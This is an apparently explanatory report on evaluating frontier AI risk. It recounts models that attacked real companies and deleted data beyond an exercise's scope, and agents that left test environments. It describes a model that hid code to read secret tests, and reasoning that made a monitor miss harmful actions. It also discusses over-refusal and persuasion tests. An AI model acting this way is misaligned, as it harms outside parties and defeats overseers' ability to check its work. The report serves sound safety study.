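- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, downloaded its users' data and deleted an account.
- An internal research model gained access to one outside system, then stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- The early version of Opus 4.6 took control of an outside party's machine and read one person's private information.

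Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. By September, it instead faulted the models for biased reasoning that favoured whatever let them continue, and for recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. Its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

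Anthropic had never tested a cyber exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. In follow-up experiments, it replayed parts of the transcripts with changes, and the results suggest other things an audit can miss.

One factor is the length of the work. The runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope just before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 40% when three turns of the model's own work came between the reminder and the action. A short audit would have measured a rate close to 90%.

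Another factor is whether the model has permission to act. In replays, Opus 4.7 acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Extra evidence that the company was real left this rate almost unchanged, at 67%, but a notice that access was forbidden cut it to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero. An audit that varied only how real the target looked would have missed the effect of permission.

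A model can also behave well in a single run by luck. The internal research model stopped by itself in the incident, but when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of the runs would stop within about 120 actions. If the chances are strongly correlated, many runs might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

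### How far to trust a model's reasoning

The first explanation of the incidents relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly identified evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. Fresh copies of the same model, shown the evidence one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to come from real systems.

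In one replay, Anthropic added signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the target was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. Someone reading the model's reasoning might have expected its behaviour to change as well.

Readable reasoning is still valuable because a monitor (usually another model that reviews an agent's work) can sometimes find harm in it that the actions alone don't reveal. Anthropic later tested one of its monitors on the incidents. The monitor would have caught the internal research model, but probably only because that model had described the harm in its reasoning. With Mythos 5, the reasoning made the monitor less likely to flag the actions. It flagged around 1% of them when it could read the reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

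Evaluators should therefore run a monitor on the same known cases with and without the model's reasoning, and report both results. If the monitor catches many more cases with the reasoning and misses few that it caught without it, the reasoning is a useful protection. A drop in that benefit from one model to the next is a warning, even if the new model behaves well in every other test. Outside evaluators need access to the reasoning to make this comparison. AISI had that access for the Anthropic models in its first round, but not for GPT-5.

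### The tests Anthropic added

Anthropic has added three simulated scenarios to its standard pre-release testing. The first is a hacking challenge that can't be solved within the permitted scope. The second consists of tasks, including ordinary programming, that the model can't finish without probing or breaking the limits of its test environment. The third is a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

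| Share of runs with | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A severely harmful action in the hacking challenge | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| An attempt to leave the test environment | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| The simulated Hugging Face attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The newer models did better, but a rate of about 30% for severely harmful actions is still concerning. Anthropic is unsure how to interpret it. The auditor was actively trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates. The newer models also took these actions only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. It would be dangerous for them to conclude the same thing on the real internet, but the test can't show how often they would.

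The zeros for the Hugging Face scenario would be weak evidence on their own, because the test might have been unable to catch anything. As a control, Anthropic used a version of Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in how tasks are scored. That model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, so the scenario can detect a model that would carry out the attack, although the tests did not include OpenAI's own agents.

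Anthropic designed the new tests around past failures, so high rates for Mythos 5 don't prove that the tests can predict new ones. A better check would be to keep some incidents secret from the people who write the tests, then see whether the tests flag the models involved. Anthropic plans to add runs that last thousands of turns and tests of groups of agents.

AISI has measured similar behaviour in OpenAI's models. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Astra may have attempted attacks more often, or it may only have been better at completing them. Evaluators should report attempts and completed attacks separately, because a company can try to train a model not to attempt attacks but should limit access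 more tightly if the model has become more skilled.

A test can also produce a weak warning that no one is required to act on. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that taught it to accept failure when a task was impossible. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found that version more usable, and Anthropic released it, but now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

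A rule written in advance could have required more testing before that choice. To distinguish a 5% rate of misconduct from a 10% rate with 80% power at 5% significance, evaluators need about 435 runs of each version, more than the 362 that Petri 2.0 used across all its scenarios. The framework should state the smallest increase in misconduct that would matter and require enough runs to detect it. Until those runs are complete, the developer shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as grounds for choosing the more convenient model.

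## Testing for automated AI research

Frameworks track a model's ability to speed up AI research, even though it can do this without hurting anyone, because faster research leaves less time to test each new model and correct its faults before a more capable one arrives. Some economic models predict that automating AI research could compress many years of progress at the current rate into months, according to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025).

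In the invented example of the eight-hour hacking threshold, the company had to act once models could solve challenges just under three hours long. If AI research went twice as fast, so that this length doubled every two months instead of every four, the company would have to act at one hour. Some delays can't be shortened to match, because in a laboratory trial, for example, cells still grow at the same speed and participants still need weeks to learn.

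A threshold for this risk therefore has to describe a pace of progress or a degree of automation. Zinner explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) that Anthropic's policy has a threshold that can be reached in two ways. Either a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would at baseline. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

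### What each indicator misses

| Indicator | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Length of research task | How long an expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time | Work that is hard to score, and whether the model changes the pace of real research |
| Share of research work that AI leads | How much of a company's work the model does while people only supervise | Whether that work was holding up progress |
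| Overall speed-up | How fast models improve, compared with an earlier period | The cause, and any acceleration that has not yet produced a model |

Outsiders can measure only the first indicator without the company's records, because all they need for it is access to the model. But a test of what a model can do doesn't show how much research its developer gets done with it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point about public benchmarks in general.

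Companies have also used staff surveys and measures of code output, which are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants reported a median threefold gain in speed from AI tools, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, warns that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic's staff merge each day doesn't mean eight times as much research. He still estimates from his models that the gain per researcher is more than twofold, though some of his colleagues dispute this.

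None of these figures shows whether safety research is also speeding up. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic estimates safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in one week of July 2026. The company cautions that safety research often needs less computing power than training does, so the percentage is a poor measure of effort. A more informative measure would be how long the company takes to find and fix a serious fault, compared with the time between models.

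### Eleven hours, or more than 270

METR measures task length at 50% reliability, using the same kind of curve as the tests of hacking ability. In January, METR (2026) expanded its set to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more.

In June 2026, METR (2026) applied the measure to GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. Sol had, for example, hidden code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. In another task it extracted the source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

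| How METR counts cheating | Estimated task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; it discards the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Suppose a model attempts a 20-hour task ten times, with four honest successes, three honest failures and three runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as a failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as a success. The task is therefore too long for the model under the first rule but within its reach under the other two. Because the set has so few long tasks, a handful of such runs can shift the overall estimate.

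If a framework had set a threshold at 40 hours, a working week, whether Sol reached it would have depended entirely on how METR scored cheating. Counting cheating as failure probably understates what a model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might have been able to do the work without it. Counting it as success gives a model credit for research when it only found an answer key. Discarding the runs assumes that the model cheats as often on easy tasks as on hard ones, and it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

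METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. That conclusion may well be right, but the test contributed little to it. A framework should fix the scoring rule in advance, require all three figures, and reject the result if they fall on different sides of the threshold. The evaluators can then repair the faulty tasks and rerun them with clearer instructions, since METR thinks the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats.

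A task also has to be easy to score to be included in such a set. Epoch AI cautions that the recent acceleration in benchmark results may not extend to work whose correctness is harder to verify. Choosing a promising research question is an example of such work.

### A quarter of the work at less than twice the pace

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The company collected about 15,000 research tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories, with 378 categories at the most detailed level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

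At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

That July, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the threshold for acceleration. Its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold.

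Both findings can hold because leading a task is not the same as removing the delay it causes. Suppose every task takes equally long, and Claude finishes the 26% that it leads instantly while the rest continues as before. The company still needs 74% of the original time, so its pace rises only 1 ÷ 0.74, or 1.35 times. A doubling could also happen while AI leads nothing. If AI made 90% of the work 2.5 times as fast under close human direction, the pace would rise by:

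1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 2.5) ≈ 2.2

In October, Anthropic staff reported in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Even if the figure were accurate, the same arithmetic implies that the company's pace would only about double if 45% of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, didn't speed up at all.

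A threshold that required action once AI led a quarter of the research would have triggered in August, whereas Anthropic's threshold for a doubled pace did not. The share changes early, because the way people work changes before the resulting models exist, but nobody knows which share corresponds to a dangerous pace. It is best used for an early-warning threshold, with the hard threshold set on the pace itself. The company would have to check the share often, since a yearly review could have missed the entire rise from 1% to 26%.

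### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

Anthropic's private version of the August report was less certain than the public one. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company said in the private version that the overall speed-up had plausibly exceeded a factor of two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

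METR staff also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, until late October, with access to internal data and employees. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, so outsiders who tested only public models would have measured a smaller acceleration.

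*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable analyses, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR warned that progress in the baseline period may have been unusually slow, and that its index covers only tasks that are easy to check.

An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 neither establishes a doubling nor excludes one. A rule to act once the data establish a doubling would not have triggered in October, but a rule to act unless the data exclude one would have. The framework has to specify which rule applies, and the second is safer when the risk is running out of time.

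It also has to specify how much of the acceleration must come from AI. METR guessed about 80%, with substantial uncertainty. AI would then account for 0.72 of the extra 0.9 in METR's estimate, a speed-up of 1.72 from AI alone. That is less than two, but Anthropic's policy requires only that automation explain a substantial part of the doubling. Partly because she read the policy this way, Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the unredacted report.

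On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. Zinner reports that the company cited its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had concluded that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic count an expected doubling as well as an observed one.

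Allowing forecasts is sensible because the research behind a faster trend is already months old by the time the trend shows up in benchmark scores. But Anthropic didn't say which future models it meant, or how much acceleration it expected and when. A company that relies on a forecast should publish at least a figure and a date, so that others can check the forecast later.

### When the developer holds the data

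A developer that measures its own acceleration has a reason to overstate it, since a high figure may impress investors, and a reason to understate it, since a low figure postpones costly protections. The difference between Anthropic's two August reports is a mild example, since METR found that the public version understated the acceleration.

Using Claude to rate Claude's work adds another source of error. The model might give itself too much credit for a task that a researcher rescued, or miss help that nobody recorded. Staff or outside experts could rate a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. The company should also use the same model to rate work from old and new months, because switching to a more generous rater would look like a rise in automation. Neither check would reveal a research model that deliberately misreported its own work, which sabotage tests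 should cover.

Outside evaluators can examine the private data, but their readers may still have to take the conclusions on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, which seems the minimum an evaluator should accept.

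Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own employees. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, astrangeattractor proposes that companies track 14 metrics, drawn from experiments, staff surveys, daily operations and company structure, and share the sensitive ones only with governments or auditors. McCandlish's reason for redaction applies much less to that arrangement, because an auditor bound to secrecy can check the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

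## Testing for manipulation and harm to users

Harm to a chatbot's users usually adds up over many ordinary conversations, in which the model reassures someone who needs a doctor or agrees with someone who has decided to stop seeing friends. The rate of such replies in real use therefore matters more than the worst reply a tester can extract, and a red-teamer who gets one terrible reply after a day of trying learns little about that rate. Suppose a chatbot has 200 million conversations a week, one in a thousand involves a person in crisis, and the model handles 0.5% of those badly. That makes 1,000 bad conversations a week.

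According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation measures a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm rather than its capabilities. It can cover users who ask for something harmful and well-meaning users who ask about something risky, such as the right dose of a drug. A worried parent and someone planning an overdose could ask the same question about a dose, so evaluators have to judge a reply in its context.

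Refusing to answer can also do harm. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company's view that when a user is in crisis, "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure".

### A model that refuses everything

In a hypothetical test, evaluators give three models 400 harmful requests, 400 harmless requests that resemble them, and 200 conversations in which a user is in crisis.

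| Indicator | Model A, which refuses everything | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 100% | 97% | 55% |
| Harmless requests answered | 0% | 93% | 99% |
| Crisis conversations with adequate help | 0% | 90% | 85% |

Model A scores best on the first indicator and worst on the other two. A company that reported only refusals could present it as the safest of the three models.

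Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines the first two indicators for this reason. It gives refusals more weight because the index covers harms that almost everyone condemns. How the models rank depends on how the indicators are combined. With an ordinary average that gives refusals 70% of the weight, Model A scores 70 and Model C scores 68, so the useless model still scores higher than a flawed one. A weighted harmonic mean would give Model A zero, because a zero on either indicator makes the score zero. For a release decision, setting a separate minimum for each indicator is simpler. If each had to reach 90%, only Model B would pass.

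Evaluators also have to define what counts as a refusal. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) grades a reply as an answer if it opens with a warning and then gives the harmful information. Anthropic counts the opposite case, a reply so hedged that it doesn't help, as over-refusal.

### Anthropic's guidance, applied to one test

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* accompanies a $5 million grant programme for independent research on how AI affects users. The example below applies its advice to an invented test for emotional dependence on a chatbot.

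The evaluator starts by defining what the test should measure (the construct), such as whether the model encourages a lonely user to replace other people with the chatbot. Anthropic asks evaluators to cite evidence that the construct matters and to note any gaps. In this example the gap is large, because only research that follows real users for months could show whether the replies that fail the test lead to dependence.

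The model can fail through harmful compliance or over-refusal. Harmful compliance includes telling a user who has quarrelled with a friend that it understands them better than the friend ever will. Over-refusal includes refusing to chat with a lonely person or answering every message by recommending a therapist.

The cases should vary in severity, with a rubric for ranking them. One user might have skipped a party to talk to the chatbot, while another hasn't spoken to anyone for weeks. The evaluator reports results for each level, since a good average could hide failures in the most severe cases.

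Anthropic suggests splitting a complex construct into parts, each with its own pass or fail. For this test, the grader could answer four questions:

- Did the model discourage contact with other people?
- Did it press the user to stay when they wanted to stop?
- Did it provide the company or advice the user asked for?
- Did it suggest human help when the case was severe enough?

Separate answers show the developer what to fix. They also make an AI grader's job simpler, though the evaluator still has to check its grades against those of human experts.

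Clinicians and other specialists should help design the test and settle borderline cases. A line such as "I'm always here for you" might comfort one user and deepen another's isolation, and an engineer is not well qualified to judge which. The test should also run on the product that people use, because a consumer chatbot may have instructions and filters that are missing when an evaluator connects directly to the model. Slang, crisis services and ideas of a good reply differ between countries, so a test written for American users may not work elsewhere.

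As a rough guide, Anthropic recommends at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn ones. If a model passes all 100 items, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still about 3%. For the chatbot with 200,000 crisis conversations a week, that could mean 6,000 bad ones. If it passes all 1,000, the bound falls to about 0.3%, or 600 conversations. Dividing 100 items between two kinds of failure and two levels of severity leaves only 25 in each group, and the upper bound for a group without failures is 11%. Separate results for each group therefore require several hundred conversations.

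### Failing a conversation for one bad reply

In Anthropic's November paper, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless on its own. Business Standard reports that Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and respond to the tested model's answers, and fails the whole conversation if any reply is inappropriate. This rule makes sense for dangerous information, because good replies elsewhere in the conversation don't undo a disclosure.

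Failing a conversation for any inappropriate reply makes results depend on length. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being inappropriate, a model fails about 5% of conversations with five replies, 10% of those with ten and 18% of those with twenty. Evaluators should compare models only at the same length, or report results at several lengths. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, reports results for 1,300 simulated dialogues at each of one, three, five and seven turns.

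Conversation length can also change which model looks safest. Cisco, which sells security products, tested how well 15 models resisted attempts to get past their safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single prompts but had the lowest failure rate, about 8%, in longer conversations.

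The one-reply rule is less suitable for small faults. A clumsy phrase that the model corrects in its next message would count the same as instructions for self-harm, unless the evaluator also records severity. The rule would also be too strict for over-refusal. If a user clears up a misunderstanding with one more sentence and then gets proper help, the refusal has delayed them by a few seconds, so evaluators should judge whether the user got that help by the end of the conversation.

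### Simulated users and real ones

Simulated users let evaluators run thousands of conversations without exposing a vulnerable person to a bad reply. *SimAI* (2026) uses simulated vulnerable users to look for safety failures in several models. But these tests don't directly measure how often real users come to harm. *CompanionSafe*, for example, tells the simulated user which harmful behaviour to aim for and how to press for it, and most people don't talk to an AI companion that way.

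To estimate how often a model fails in real use, an evaluator has to know how common each kind of conversation is. Suppose a model fails in 20% of conversations under pressure and in 0.1% of others. If one real conversation in 500 involves pressure, the overall failure rate is 0.002 × 20% + 0.998 × 0.1%, or about 0.14%. If one in 50 does, the rate is about 0.5%. Evaluators can learn how common these conversations are only from records of real use, which outside evaluators rarely have.

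Even in a realistic test, a model may misbehave more or less often than it does in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that some models respected warnings more often in use than in comparable test cases, but the models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in use. If the same holds for chatbots, simulated conversations are better for comparing two models than for predicting how many people either will harm.

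### AI against trained persuaders

Researchers can measure persuasion more directly by asking people for their opinion before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from UK AISI and the University of Oxford first released in June, used this method in four preregistered experiments. The experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

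In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about something other than politics.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey participants to debating champions, and the best could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control group, and how much further AI moved it.

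| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 selected laypeople | Roughly the best tenth in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, coached | About 8 more hours, studying the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |
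| 19 professional canvassers | Long careers and a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The table understates how much AI's lead over the debaters narrowed after coaching. The 4.1-point lead comes from a different statistical analysis, in which AI had led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points. But the debaters themselves improved by only 1.0 point in that analysis, which could be due to chance.

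AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a message and replied almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to roughly human message length and reply speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to Claude and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

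When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. They could no longer detect an effect on donations. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text, so the results may not apply to people who would avoid such a conversation, or to persuaders the audience already trusts.

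### A threshold for something people may legitimately do

A threshold of "more persuasive than trained people" would be testable but would do little to single out dangerous models. The systems in the study included ChatGPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which were already in public use in 2025. Shanghai AI Lab's warning line for persuasion had a similar problem, since most of the models the lab tested had crossed it. The same persuasive ability also raised money for children, and a health service could use it to encourage vaccination.

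Artificial Analysis leaves manipulation out of its index for now because the correct response is a matter of judgment. Developers that have signed the EU Code have to assess harmful manipulation, so they can't leave it out. A workable evaluation would check whether the model deceives people or exploits their weaknesses, and would set different thresholds for different uses.

When a model is tested for fraud, a higher success rate means greater danger. *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans* (Gaetano, 2026) describes a study of romance scams in which bots got 46% of people to install a suspicious app, compared with 18% for human scammers. A designer can set an uplift threshold for fraud, much as for weapons, because no legitimate user needs the model to be good at it.

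Political persuasion needs a two-step threshold. If a model shifts opinion as much as trained persuaders do, the developer would then have to show how it persuades. One indicator is the share of the model's claims that are false. In the AISI and Oxford study, the number of claims predicted the change in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think their conversation partner had lied, so listeners' own judgment offers little protection. The threshold could require the developer to keep the share of false claims below that of human campaigners, and to show that the model refuses to run deceptive campaigns but still helps people with honest ones.

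The first step needs a fairly large study. With about 1,000 conversations for each human group, the 95% interval on AI's lead was still about three points wide, so a threshold can't usefully distinguish a lead of four points from one of five. Evaluators could use the human results as a fixed baseline and test new models against the control condition alone, with the same issues and similar participants.

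The risk also depends on how many conversations the model has and how long its effect on opinion lasts, not just on how persuasive it is in each conversation. A model that shifts opinion by 5 points in ten million conversations has far more influence than one that shifts it by 13 points in a hundred thousand. The developer has to estimate the number of conversations from real use and measure opinions again some weeks later. An effect that fades within months may do little to change lasting beliefs, but it could still affect a vote held the next day.

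## Testing safeguards and deciding what follows

A test result near a threshold doesn't settle what a company should do with a model. The company still has to find out how well its protections work and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Take the eight-hour limit for hacking challenges, with protections due at three hours, and suppose a new model solves challenges of five hours, with a 95% interval of 3.5 to 9. The decision then takes six steps:

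1. Compare the result with the margin. Even the low end of the interval is past three hours, and the high end is past the limit.
2. Test the protections on the product that people will use.
3. Put both results into the risk model and work out the range of risk that remains.
4. Release the model, restrict it to fewer users, add protections and reassess, or hold it back.
5. Record who decided, on what evidence, and who disagreed.
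6. Set a date for retesting, and name events that would bring it forward, such as a new tool or a publicly known way past a filter.

In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI promises to document why it accepts a risk, including the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. This is a good rule for the last two steps because staff who write these conditions down before release have less room to explain them away later.

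OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final decision to their own executives. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must also approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Because executives are also responsible for revenue, the record should include the advisers' recommendations so that a later reviewer can see how often the leadership overruled them.

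### Measuring the protections

| Indicator | What evaluators record | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | Share of harmful test requests that the protections block | Attackers who keep rephrasing, and routes without a filter |
| Legitimate requests wrongly stopped | Share of harmless but similar requests that they block | Users who have given up asking |
| Expert hours to defeat a protection | Hours that skilled testers spend per success | Later attackers, who can copy the method |
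| Time to detection | Time from a harmful action to an alert, and from the alert to a stop | Actions that never cause an alert |

A company can nearly always block more harmful requests by also blocking more legitimate ones. Suppose users send a chatbot 10 million biology questions a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. A filter that stops 95% of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest lets 50 harmful questions through and blocks about 50,000 legitimate ones. A stricter setting that stops 99% and wrongly blocks 3% lets only 10 through but blocks about 300,000. Whether stopping 40 more harmful questions justifies blocking about 250,000 more legitimate ones depends on what those 40 could lead to, so the setting should be stricter for biological weapons than for rude jokes. Anthropic exempts some vetted users from its filters, which means a strict setting blocks fewer legitimate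 questions, but it also gives attackers a reason to steal those users' accounts.

The time experts need to break a safeguard shows how much work an attacker needs. If 20 testers each spend 40 hours on a filter (800 hours in total) and all fail, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence only that a success takes more than about 267 hours on average, assuming a constant chance of success per hour. That is less than seven weeks' full-time work for one person. If two of the testers succeed, one after 15 hours and the other after 30, the best estimate is about 380 hours per success, but the 95% interval runs from about 106 to 3,200 hours. These estimates cover only the first success. Once someone publishes a method, others may need only minutes to use it, so the company should also measure how quickly it can repair a weakness.

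Automation may soon make human hours a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company met its goal of building a system that finds at least as much as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. The company compared the two on its biological weapons filters. Attackers can automate their search too, so evaluators should record how much computing power each successful attack used, along with the hours.

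None of these measures matters where the protection is switched off. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The filters may have been as strong as the company believed, but they covered less of its traffic than it thought. An evaluator should therefore list every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors, and check that the protection is running on each.

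For agents, speed of detection can matter more than the share of actions blocked. OpenAI replayed the records of the Hugging Face attack with its newer monitoring in place. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI had expanded the monitoring after that attack, so replaying it is an easy test.

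An incident in September 2026 was a better test, because nobody had designed the monitoring around it. A model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Three rules for an uncertain result

Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate on a dangerous task, and the model succeeds in 7 of 100 runs. The 95% confidence interval is about 3% to 14%, so the model's true success rate could be above or below the threshold, and the next step depends on the decision rule.

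| Rule | After 7 successes in 100 | Effect of a weaker test | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on proof | The company carries on as before | Fewer models trigger protections | A dangerous model goes out unprotected |
| Act on doubt | The company adds protections | More models trigger protections | Needless delay and blocked users |
| Require a safety case | The company waits until it can argue that the model is safe enough | The argument is harder to make | A persuasive argument that is wrong |

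The choice between proof and doubt implies a judgement about costs. Let *p* be the probability that the model is over the threshold, *C* the cost of protections it doesn't need, and *L* the loss if it needed them and didn't have them. If the protections would prevent the loss, acting is worthwhile when:

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, so *p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*)

A company that waits until it is 95% sure of a danger before acting treats a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. The reverse is true of a company that acts when it is only 5% sure. False alarms block legitimate users and can set the company back weeks against a competitor, but it is hard to see how that could be 19 times as bad as helping someone start an epidemic.

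Requiring protections whenever a danger can't be ruled out also gives the company a reason to test well, since a better test is its only way to avoid protections it doesn't need. If protections were required only after the danger was proven, a company could avoid them by testing badly.

Doubt about whether a model is dangerous stops being a useful trigger for protections once no test can rule the danger out. Anthropic (2026) was close to that point in February, when it wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated research was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. If every new model triggers the same protections, the company still needs an argument about whether those protections are enough.

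### What a safety case has to carry

Anthropic has practised writing such an argument. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from misaligned models was very low but not fully negligible. It was published alongside an internal review and a review by METR.

Anthropic organised the misalignment part of its August 2026 risk report around eight claims, two of which show how the parts of a case depend on each other. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that runs through its behaviour without the company knowing. The other is that if such misalignment exists, the company is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If the chance of such misalignment were 2% and the chance of prevention were 60%, both invented numbers, the chance of an unprevented catastrophe would be at most 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%.

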